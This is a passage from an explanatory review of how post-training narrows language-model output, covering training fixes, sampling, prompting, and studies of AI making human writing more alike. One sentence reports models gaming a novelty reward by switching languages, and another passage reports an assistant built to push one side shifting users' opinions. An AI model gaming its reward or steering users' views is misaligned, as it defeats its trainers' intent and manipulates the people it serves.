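The effect is like raising the temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, and a single bad token can ruin the rest of a sentence. Slocum and colleagues show this with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The ordinary DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories turned into fragments of code. The new method, at a setting equivalent to a temperature of 2, produced readable stories with new names and different relatives. The plots changed less, since every example in the paper still has a seriously ill relative.

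In tests on a Mistral model, the method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than ordinary temperature on all nine pairs of measures. It beat the best available sampling methods on six of the nine. It also made the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions less overconfident. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest school mathematics problems, the model solved 10% more of them than with ordinary DPO and 4% more than with DPO at a raised temperature.

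When only one answer counted, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and quality fell as η increased. Slocum and colleagues therefore recommend setting η well below the value that would fully match the raters' views.

### Levelling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and adjust the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), aims to make all good answers equally likely. It works in three steps:

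- Choose a threshold τ, and count every answer with a reward of at least τ as good.
- Among the good answers in the current batch, pick the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, z.
- Give every good answer y the reward R(z) + β · (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards unchanged.

The extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's preference for common answers. For the two solution methods with reference probabilities of 30% and 2%, the extra reward for the rare one is β · ln 15, which is about 0.27 if β is 0.1 and 0.003 if β is 0.001.

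In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both about equally often while keeping the right format. The results on open-ended requests are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on real user requests and tested it with several measures of variety:

| Training | Varied wording (EAD) | Varied meaning (embeddings) | Different answers | Quality (separate reward model) |
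|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 | 1.28 |
| MARA | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| MARA, swapped penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 | 1.60 |

MARA made wording more varied without lowering quality scores, but variety in meaning was no better than with the ordinary methods. These results only partly support the claim on the paper's project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The count of different answers has a margin of error of about 0.25, so only the version with the swapped penalty stands out on that measure.

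One possible reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, not ideas. If one idea has a thousand good phrasings and another has ten, the first still gets a hundred times as much probability. MARA also treats every answer above the threshold as equally good, so if the reward model mistakenly gives a strange text a high score, MARA will make that text as common as the best answers.

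Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling divides each answer's reward by the share of answers in its group that have the same outcome. If the model gives twelve answers with outcome A and four with outcome B, and each would otherwise earn a reward of 1, each A now earns 1.33 and each B earns 4. Both outcomes earn 16 in total, so training no longer reinforces A more strongly because it is more common.

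They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems that each have a known list of valid solutions. Ordinary GRPO found 16% of the solutions to the cause-and-effect problems, and the scaled version found 44%. On the other two types of problem, the share rose from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%.

The method needs outcomes that software can count. Two stories are almost never identical, so using it on stories would first require someone to decide which ones count as the same. The method's results also depend on its settings. On the problems about cause and effect, the share of solutions found ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the size of the group and a limit on how far the rewards could grow. The 44% in the main results matches the best of these settings.

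The method's target can also give the best answers too little probability. Without a KL penalty, the method makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, which works well if wrong answers get no reward. But if one excellent answer gets a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones get 0.1 each, the excellent answer would appear only 9% of the time.

### Rewarding answers for being different

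Two further methods measure how much an answer differs from the others. Lanchantin and colleagues' Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) uses the ordinary DPO objective and changes only the training pairs. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them. DivPO uses the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one, whereas standard practice pairs the best answer with the worst. The parameter ρ controls how many answers count as high- or low-scoring.

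In the first test, a small Llama model generated random people, each with a name, a city and a job. Before training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. After DPO on freshly generated answers, on average only 8.5% of the names, cities and jobs were distinct, compared with 54.1% after DivPO. The paper's abstract reports this as 45.6% more diversity, but that figure is the difference in percentage points, and the share of distinct answers was actually more than six times as high with DivPO.

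When asked to list five words for a story with a given title, a model trained with DivPO used 74.6% more different words than one trained with DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model suggested "witness" in 11 of 16 lists. The DivPO model's most common word, "omniscient", appeared five times, and the two sets of lists had the same average quality score. When a model turned such lists into full stories, higher values of ρ still raised variety and lowered quality.

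Li and colleagues include variety in the reward. Their method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), uses a classifier to decide whether two answers say essentially the same thing. An answer's variety score is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun on "bug", each of those scores 2/3 and the other two score 1. The software multiplies this score by the quality reward, so an answer must be both good and different from the others to earn the full reward.

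The table shows the results for the small Llama model. The win rates include the correction for length.

| Training | Win rate | Different answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING kept the original model's variety and still produced the best answers. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it raised the number of different answers from 2.95 to 4.26, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 2.31. It also helped in competition mathematics, where it beat GRPO by 2 to 4 percentage points when the model had one attempt and by 8 to 10 points when it had 128. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that tries more approaches during training also finds better ones.

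The figures probably overstate DARLING's gain in variety somewhat. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so the model was trained to produce the kind of difference that the test measures. The evidence for better quality is stronger, because quality improved on several separate tests. There was no improvement on one set of difficult general requests, where DARLING scored 31.1% and plain GRPO 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

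The main drawback is that the method needs a classifier. Li and colleagues had to train a second one for mathematics, using labels from a large Llama model. A simpler score that counted unusual four-word sequences worked less well, and the models learned to exploit it. On mathematics problems, they switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was, which made the text unusual without changing the solution.

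None of these papers reports that a developer has used its method in a released model. Meta researchers worked on both DivPO and DARLING, but those papers describe only experimental versions of open Llama and Qwen models. Companies rarely publish the full training objective of their flagship assistants, so they could be using some of these methods without outsiders knowing.

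## What sampling settings and prompts can change

Training determines how a model assigns probabilities to tokens, and few people can change that. But anyone who sends requests to a model can change the prompt, and some can also change the sampling settings, which control how the software picks tokens.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

A model first gives every token a score z, known as a logit. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

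pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling at temperature T has the same effect as raising every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. At a temperature of 2, their square roots are 0.995 and 0.1, which rescale to about 91% and 9%, so the rare token becomes about nine times as likely as before.

Raising the temperature adds much less variety when the gap between two tokens' logits is larger. A gap of g nats means that one token is e^g times as likely as the other, so the 99/1 split is a gap of 4.6 nats. At 14 nats, the top token is 1.2 million times as likely. A temperature of 2 halves that gap to 7 nats, but the alternative still has a probability below one in a thousand.

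Two other common settings, top-p and min-p, remove unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps tokens from the most likely down until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. In the earlier example from Jurafsky and Martin, the next token was "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). A top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three, which add up to 0.92.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p, which sets the cut-off as a fraction of the top token's probability. A min-p of 0.1 drops every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. In the example, the cut-off is 0.044, so all four tokens stay. If the top token had a probability of 0.99, the cut-off would be 0.099, and min-p would drop a token with a probability of 0.01. After either kind of cut, the software rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them.

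Top-p and min-p only remove candidate tokens, so neither can make a narrow model's output more varied by itself. They are useful because they allow higher temperatures with less risk of incoherent text.

### Why nonsense comes before new ideas

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the right token has a probability of 99% and a thousand unsuitable tokens share the other 1% equally. Raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor, so at 2 the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 76%. At 1.4 they have 21%, so about one token in five would be wrong.

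The choice between two ideas may depend on a single token. If "river" leads "thief" by 7 nats, a temperature of 1.4 raises the probability of "thief" to only 0.7%. Raising the temperature would make the sentence incoherent long before it changed the metaphor, much as janus found with text-davinci-002.

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of temperature by using the prompt "Write a story" to generate 100 stories from a Llama 2 model at each of seven temperatures between almost 0 and 2. Higher temperatures made the stories slightly more novel and moderately less coherent, but did not generally move them into new regions of the embedding space.

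Cutting off unlikely tokens keeps text readable. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) tested several such rules on creative writing by comparing their replies with the model's most probable reply to each request. At very high temperatures, η-sampling, an older rule, won almost no comparisons, while min-p still won about half. But these win rates measure quality, and a readable reply can still contain the usual idea.

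In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2 with a min-p of 0.1. Fewer pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.9, but 81% were still above 0.7. One possible reason is that, if the software applies the temperature first, these settings still remove every token that was originally less than a hundredth as likely as the top one.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

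In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to make random choices with stated odds, 200 times per task at a temperature of 1. When it had to pick evenly among five options, it gave the same answer 94.3% of the time. When it had to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time. Reversing the odds changed the answer to B, so it did follow part of the instructions.

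Asking only for a random number gave similar results. The model chose 42 in 78% of its picks from 1 to 100 and 7 in 97% of its picks from 1 to 10. Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 nats between the top two tokens on some tasks. Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the API allows at most 2. Even the smallest gap they report, 3.75 nats, would require a temperature above 4.

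The model did much better when it described the distribution in a single reply, either as a list of examples or as probabilities. Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. The average error was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time. One of those eight had the model work through a sampling procedure step by step, which failed because the procedure needed a random number and the numbers the model produced were not random.

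This comparison somewhat favors the descriptions, because the prompts had already stated the odds. A harder test used 100 survey questions whose results the model had to estimate. A single description had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the researchers asked the model to answer as 100 different people and pooled the replies. The model therefore had useful information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers did not show.

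In three families of small open models, the base versions had average errors of about 0.2 on similar tasks, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for the assistants, so the cause isn't simply that neural networks can't make random choices. A developer who needs random choices can have the model state the probabilities, then draw from them with an ordinary random number generator.

### Chat templates and the first words of a reply

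Chat software wraps each request in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small open chat models the same instructions with and without the template. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When they asked one model for 1,024 random news headlines, nearly all the headlines were about science with the template, but without it the headlines also covered sports, health and politics.

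Replacing the official markers with meaningless ones restored only a little variety. Plain labels for the user and the assistant worked better, but still gave less variety than the bare instruction. Raising the temperature helped less when the template was present. Telling the model to be creative made travel recommendations more varied than the bare instruction did, hardly changed stories, and made book recommendations less varied than before.

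Removing the template lowered one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 24%, and a reward model scored its replies to general questions higher with the template than without it. Some of the extra variety may therefore have come from worse answers. But when Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on bare instructions, it scored 44% on the mathematics and gave more varied answers than the templated model on eight of nine tasks. Much of the loss in quality seems to come from using a format that differs from the one in training.

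The template matters partly because it affects how the reply begins. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the most extreme cases, post-training reduced this number from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. The number also tended to fall as a reply got longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

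In another experiment, a large Llama base model wrote the replies, but a small Llama assistant supplied a word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these words came near the beginning of a reply, and they were enough to make the rest of the base model's text much more predictable. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that a cheerful opening led a base model to the river metaphor.

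Yang and colleagues conclude that sampling settings barely affect assistants, with accuracy on science questions changing by less than 10%. But in their own results, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 50.5% for the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, a relative drop of about 20%, and by only 3% for the larger assistant. The test measured accuracy, so it gives only indirect evidence about the variety of ideas.

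### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also proposed a way around it, which they call verbalized sampling. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks the model to "generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke.

The model still gives its most likely answer, but the method changes the question so that this answer contains more variety. When asked for one joke, a model tends to give a particular one, and in one example it told the same joke, about coffee that got mugged, all five times. When asked for five jokes at once, it is most likely to list different ones. Asking for each joke's probability as well should make the list resemble the spread of jokes in the training text. In a test of this idea, Claude Sonnet 4 estimated the probability of each of the 50 US states as an answer to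 "Name a US state". Averaged over ten trials, its estimates closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of web text.

The table compares verbalized sampling with separate requests and a plain list. The first three rows show embedding diversity in percent, averaged across models. The last three show people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, of how much two answers differed.

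| | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human ratings | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human ratings | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human ratings | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks the model for a list of responses with their probabilities, raised embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over separate requests. Asking for a list without probabilities gave 59 to 89% of that gain. The list also accounted for most of the improvement in human ratings of diversity for jokes, but the ratings for stories barely improved until the prompt asked for probabilities.

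The gain came from more than avoiding repeats within a list. Zhang and colleagues pooled 30 answers from six separate requests, so 86% of the pairs they compared came from different lists.

One experiment tested a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model after preference tuning. Its poems had 23.8% of the base model's diversity when requested separately and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Training had therefore not erased the model's ability to write varied poems, but verbalized sampling may not have recovered two thirds of the base model's ideas, because two sets of poems can be equally varied and have nothing in common.

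The method works less well with small models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions, and the basic prompt lowered quality more in the smaller models. Quality also fell when the list was too long. Asking the model to reason first gave the most varied poems and stories, and it raised quality in the larger models.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports more varied answers when a single prompt asked for as many answers as possible than when it asked for one or two at a time. Jang and colleagues' description prompt is nearly the same as verbalized sampling, and the two performed about equally on their survey questions. However, an error of 0.22 on those questions means the stated probabilities can be quite inaccurate.

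### Whether only retraining can help

Jiang and colleagues originally took the failure of min-p as a sign that developers need to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, and that *Artificial Hivemind* did not test any changes to training. The experiments in the previous section partly fill the second gap by showing that several new training methods increased variety, but they don't show that only training can help.

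Schaeffer and colleagues also question whether min-p was a fair test. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), an earlier paper led by Schaeffer, reanalysed the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, who had left out a third of the scores. The full data showed no advantage for min-p in quality, diversity or the balance between them, and neither did a second set of ratings. If min-p does not increase diversity, its failure to fix homogeneity is not surprising.

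Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompts by asking 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Another asked it to think of the metaphor most models would use and then choose a different one. Each rewording did better than the plain request in 80 to 92% of the comparisons across topics and embedding measures. The poet prompt worked best and produced the shortest answers, so longer answers can't explain the result.

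The gain in the variety of ideas was less certain. With the best rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, but the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to about 40%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were good.

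This is enough to reject the claim that prompts cannot affect measured variety. Whether they can add many good new ideas remains open.

Karouzos and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They write that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. Their evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which switching off Olmo's written reasoning hardly increased the variety of its answers.

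That experiment rules out the explanation that written reasoning causes the narrowing each time the model answers, but it leaves other remedies untested because the researchers used the same prompts and a temperature of 0.6 throughout. Their broader conclusion has the same weakness as the one drawn from min-p's failure. The two sets of results are compatible if training sets the model's defaults but leaves alternatives that a different request can bring out. Karouzos and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model may also have had fewer alternatives to bring out than the much larger Tülu model that Zhang and colleagues tested.

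### Lists, personas, seeds, bans and several models

Users can combine these techniques, but they need many replies to tell whether a prompt works. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that users who judge a prompt by a single reply can mistake ordinary sampling variation for an effect of the wording.

Asking for a list of answers is the simplest well-supported way to get more varied outputs. Asking for "another" in the same conversation also helps, because the model's earlier answers are in its context. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this worked almost as well as a list for jokes, but less well for poems and stories.

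The poet prompt worked because it asked for unusual images. Giving the model a series of ordinary personas is less reliable because each persona can have its own fixed answer. In Jang and colleagues' survey tests, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 attempts. Varying the option order, question wording and persona position reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.36. On open-ended questions, rephrasing alone multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7.

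**Random seeds.** Some users add a random word or number to the prompt to get more varied outputs. There is little direct evidence that this works. Yang and colleagues found that replacing the start of a text with random tokens widened the choice of next tokens only briefly. Jang and colleagues found that random changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect on survey answers. To make a difference, a seed probably has to change the content of the request, for example by adding a random profession or place to a story. It should also come from outside the model, because a model asked for a random number is likely to give 42.

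When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of its answers. This is less concentrated than 78%, but still far from random. In the character-name study, new favourites also replaced the banned ones.

Using several models can produce a better set of different answers than using one. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 open models and scored each set by the total quality of its different answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. On 1,000 requests from real users, the best single model scored 23.8%. This was a very small Olmo model that gave many different answers of low quality. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised the score to 25.6%, and picking the best model for each request would have raised it to 33.0%.

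In practice, nobody knows beforehand which model will do best. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict the best model. It scored 26.3% on a held-out set of these requests, and 26.7% when it chose two models. On a separate set of requests, splitting the answers between the two best models did slightly worse than using the best one alone. Mixing models helps somewhat, but adding a weaker model can reduce quality more than it increases variety. Mixing also can't help much with questions such as "Name a tree", where nearly all models give the same answer.

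### What ordinary users get

Few people who want a joke ask for five jokes with probabilities. Most ask for one and have no reason to suspect that thousands of others got the same reply. Temperature is mainly a setting for developers, and even they are losing access to it. Anthropic lets developers set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, reports that temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens) no longer have any effect on the later Claude Opus 4.7.

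Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies can make the change for their users by putting instructions in the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes a conversation, or by rewording requests automatically. A company could also have the model write five stories with a probability for each, then show the user one picked at random. Always showing the most probable story would give everyone the same one again.

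## Effects on people's writing and creative work

People who write with a language model usually choose among its suggestions, edit them and add their own text, so the finished texts can vary more than the model's replies. Even so, experiments since 2023 have repeatedly found that AI can improve each person's text while making the group's texts more alike.

A language model can raise the average quality of a group of stories while making them less varied, as an invented example shows. Five writers each have their own plot, which readers would rate 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. A model then offers all five the same plot, which readers would rate 7. The three writers with the weakest plots take it, and the other two keep theirs. The average rating rises from 6 to 7.2 and nobody's story gets worse, but the group now has three different plots instead of five. Someone who reads only one of the stories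 is probably better off, but someone who reads all five gets the same plot three times.

### Ideas from a model

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. About 88% of those who could ask for an idea did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

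Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness meant roughly how publishable the story was. The gains went mainly to less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified with a test in which writers list ten words as different from each other as possible. For these writers, five ideas raised novelty ratings by 10.7% and ratings of how well written the story was by up to 26.6%. The most creative writers gained almost nothing, and the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared.

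The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 points with up to five. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. The effect is statistically clear but not obviously large, and the range is an unreliable basis for judging its size because it depends on the two most extreme stories.

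Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off. In the invented example, none of the three writers who used the model's plot has a reason to give it up.

*Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect*, a later extension of the experiment, suggests that the narrow supply of ideas caused the convergence, rather than AI help itself. Researchers used ten different AI personas to generate 300 plots in advance and checked that the plots varied. People who received these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who wrote alone. However, someone who simply asks an assistant for a plot doesn't get one from a set prepared this way.

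*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards meant to aid creativity with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". The 33 people in the analysis used both tools on tasks such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with.

People had about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and these ideas covered 27% more categories. Each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. The average distance from the group's typical idea was 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards.

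The result is fragile. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the tools did not clearly differ in how many ideas they produced that nobody else had. The study also had no group without a tool, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT reduced variety, the cards increased it, or both. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the cards leave more room for individual differences because people have to interpret them, whereas a chatbot's answer already looks finished.

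### Sentences from a model

Models can also supply the text itself. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. The writers worked without a model, with the base model davinci, or with the post-trained text-davinci-003. When those using a model pressed a key, it offered five ways to continue. They accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and each model contributed roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

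| | Alone | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of main points between essays (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Share of five-word sequences that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only the post-trained model made the essays significantly more alike. In every row, the base model's results fall between those for the post-trained model and those for people writing alone, so the base model may have had a small effect that the study could not detect. The extra repetition came from the text the post-trained model supplied. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone, which suggests they had not started to imitate the model, at least within a single session.

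Those writers could only accept or reject continuations. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people use GPT-5 mini however they liked. In one study, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had access to the model. The researchers promised half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for quality.

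Most people with access to a language model asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". People rarely submitted them unchanged. On average, the first drafts were 43% more similar to each other than the finished texts were, as measured by embeddings. Editing therefore restored much of the variety, but the finished texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

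The bonus for originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures but modestly lowered their quality. It had no clear effect on the stories, where the groups were smaller. Only the most original entries could win this bonus, while anyone whose text was good enough could win the other, so the two bonuses differed in competitiveness as well as aim. The result still weakens the social dilemma, since writers who benefit from standing out have a reason to move away from the model's draft.

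In the story study, people who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. They sent the AI almost three requests on average, so they were using it but rejecting much of what it wrote. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because people chose how much to keep, and those who kept little may already have had more distinctive ideas. Experience with AI did not seem to help, as more experienced users tended to keep more of its text.

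*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a metaphor-writing experiment that compared AI help with ideas to AI help with wording. Variety fell when AI supplied the ideas but not when it refined people's own. Writers whose ideas came from AI got higher individual ratings, so they benefited individually while the group's variety fell, a conflict Doshi and Hauser also found.

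### The average effect

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is the most comprehensive summary so far, combining 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, meaning that the AI-assisted work was more similar by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a random AI-assisted text would be more typical of its group than a random unaided text is of its own group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

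De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that publication bias explains the result, so it does not seem to depend on researchers leaving failed experiments unpublished. Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. There was no strong evidence of differences between these open tasks, writing and visual art.

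People who use a model plausibly converge more on defined problems than on open ones, because a defined problem has fewer sensible answers and the model's first suggestion is more likely to be one of them. The average effect across tasks is therefore a poor guide to any particular use. A company that asks its whole staff for ways to cut costs should expect more convergence than a writing class whose students can choose their own subjects.

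### When a model edits finished text

Asking a model to polish a finished draft seems safer, because the ideas are already the writer's. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this with 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite each text, then compared how much the texts varied in complexity before and after. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

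Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50%, equivalent to a fall of 11 to 29% in the standard deviation. In the main results, the variance fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text, and ten of those falls were statistically significant. The exception was Llama 3 when told to correct the syntax and grammar of papers, which made them about 23% more varied.

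The rewriting result comes from only these 2,000 texts and from models that are now old. A press release from Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) leads with the full study's total of more than 880,000 texts, but most of the other texts belong to a separate analysis of trends over time.

Newer models also make heavy changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the original essays and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own.

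The students made small changes that moved their essays in different directions in the embedding space. The models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. This happened even when they were asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. When asked for minimal edits, the models still used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns, so phrases like "I think" and stories about personal experience tended to disappear.

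In one example, a student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that rewriting preserves meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. Neither study shows how often a model changes what the writer meant. A whole-text embedding may change little when an edit reverses one crucial sentence, and a lot when only the style changes. Researchers could instead ask the writers whether the edited version still expresses their view.

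The expert comments also make the grammar test harder to interpret, since some asked for changes to the argument. But the comments can't explain the whole effect. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the models without them, and the shifts were generally larger.

### Opinions in co-written text

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini. Of those with access, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 had it write much of the essay.

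The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase; a rise from 30% to about 51% would be one example. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone were with theirs. Light users' essays resembled those written without help.

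The experiment doesn't show that heavy use caused the neutrality, because participants chose how much to use the model. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The model probably contributed, since assistants often present both sides by default, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

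Writing with a model can also influence what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Using this assistant shifted people's posts towards its side, according to 500 independent judges, and also shifted their answers in a survey afterwards.

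This shows that a deliberate slant can affect opinions, at least for a few minutes, but not that the change lasts or that the weaker, less consistent leanings of ordinary assistants have the same effect. An assistant that pushes everyone towards one side also affects variety differently from one that helps each user argue their own case.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation of how language models influence writers, based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 co-writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of writing and displaced some of the work of coming up with ideas. The writers did not notice any influence and felt in full control because they could always change the text, so the option to edit may protect people less than it seems to.

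### Culture and identity

If a model's suggestions reflect one culture, they will change some people's writing more than others'. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

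The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. They influenced both what people wrote about, such as which foods they chose, and how they wrote about it. Some Indian participants described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The Americans also gained more efficiency from the suggestions, and the Indians had to do more work to get a similar benefit.

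The groups were small, with 24 Indians writing without AI. Participants also could not tell the model anything about themselves, and autocomplete in email and word processors usually doesn't allow this either. A chatbot user can explain that an essay is for readers in Chennai, which might reduce the effect, but the experiment did not test this.

In the metaphor experiment, AI's effect on the variety of a group's metaphors depended on how people used it. As a group, people writing in English as a second language produced more varied metaphors than native speakers did, but this advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. The most varied sets came from people who developed their ideas in their native language. When these writers used AI for ideas in that language, their individual ratings and the group's variety both improved.

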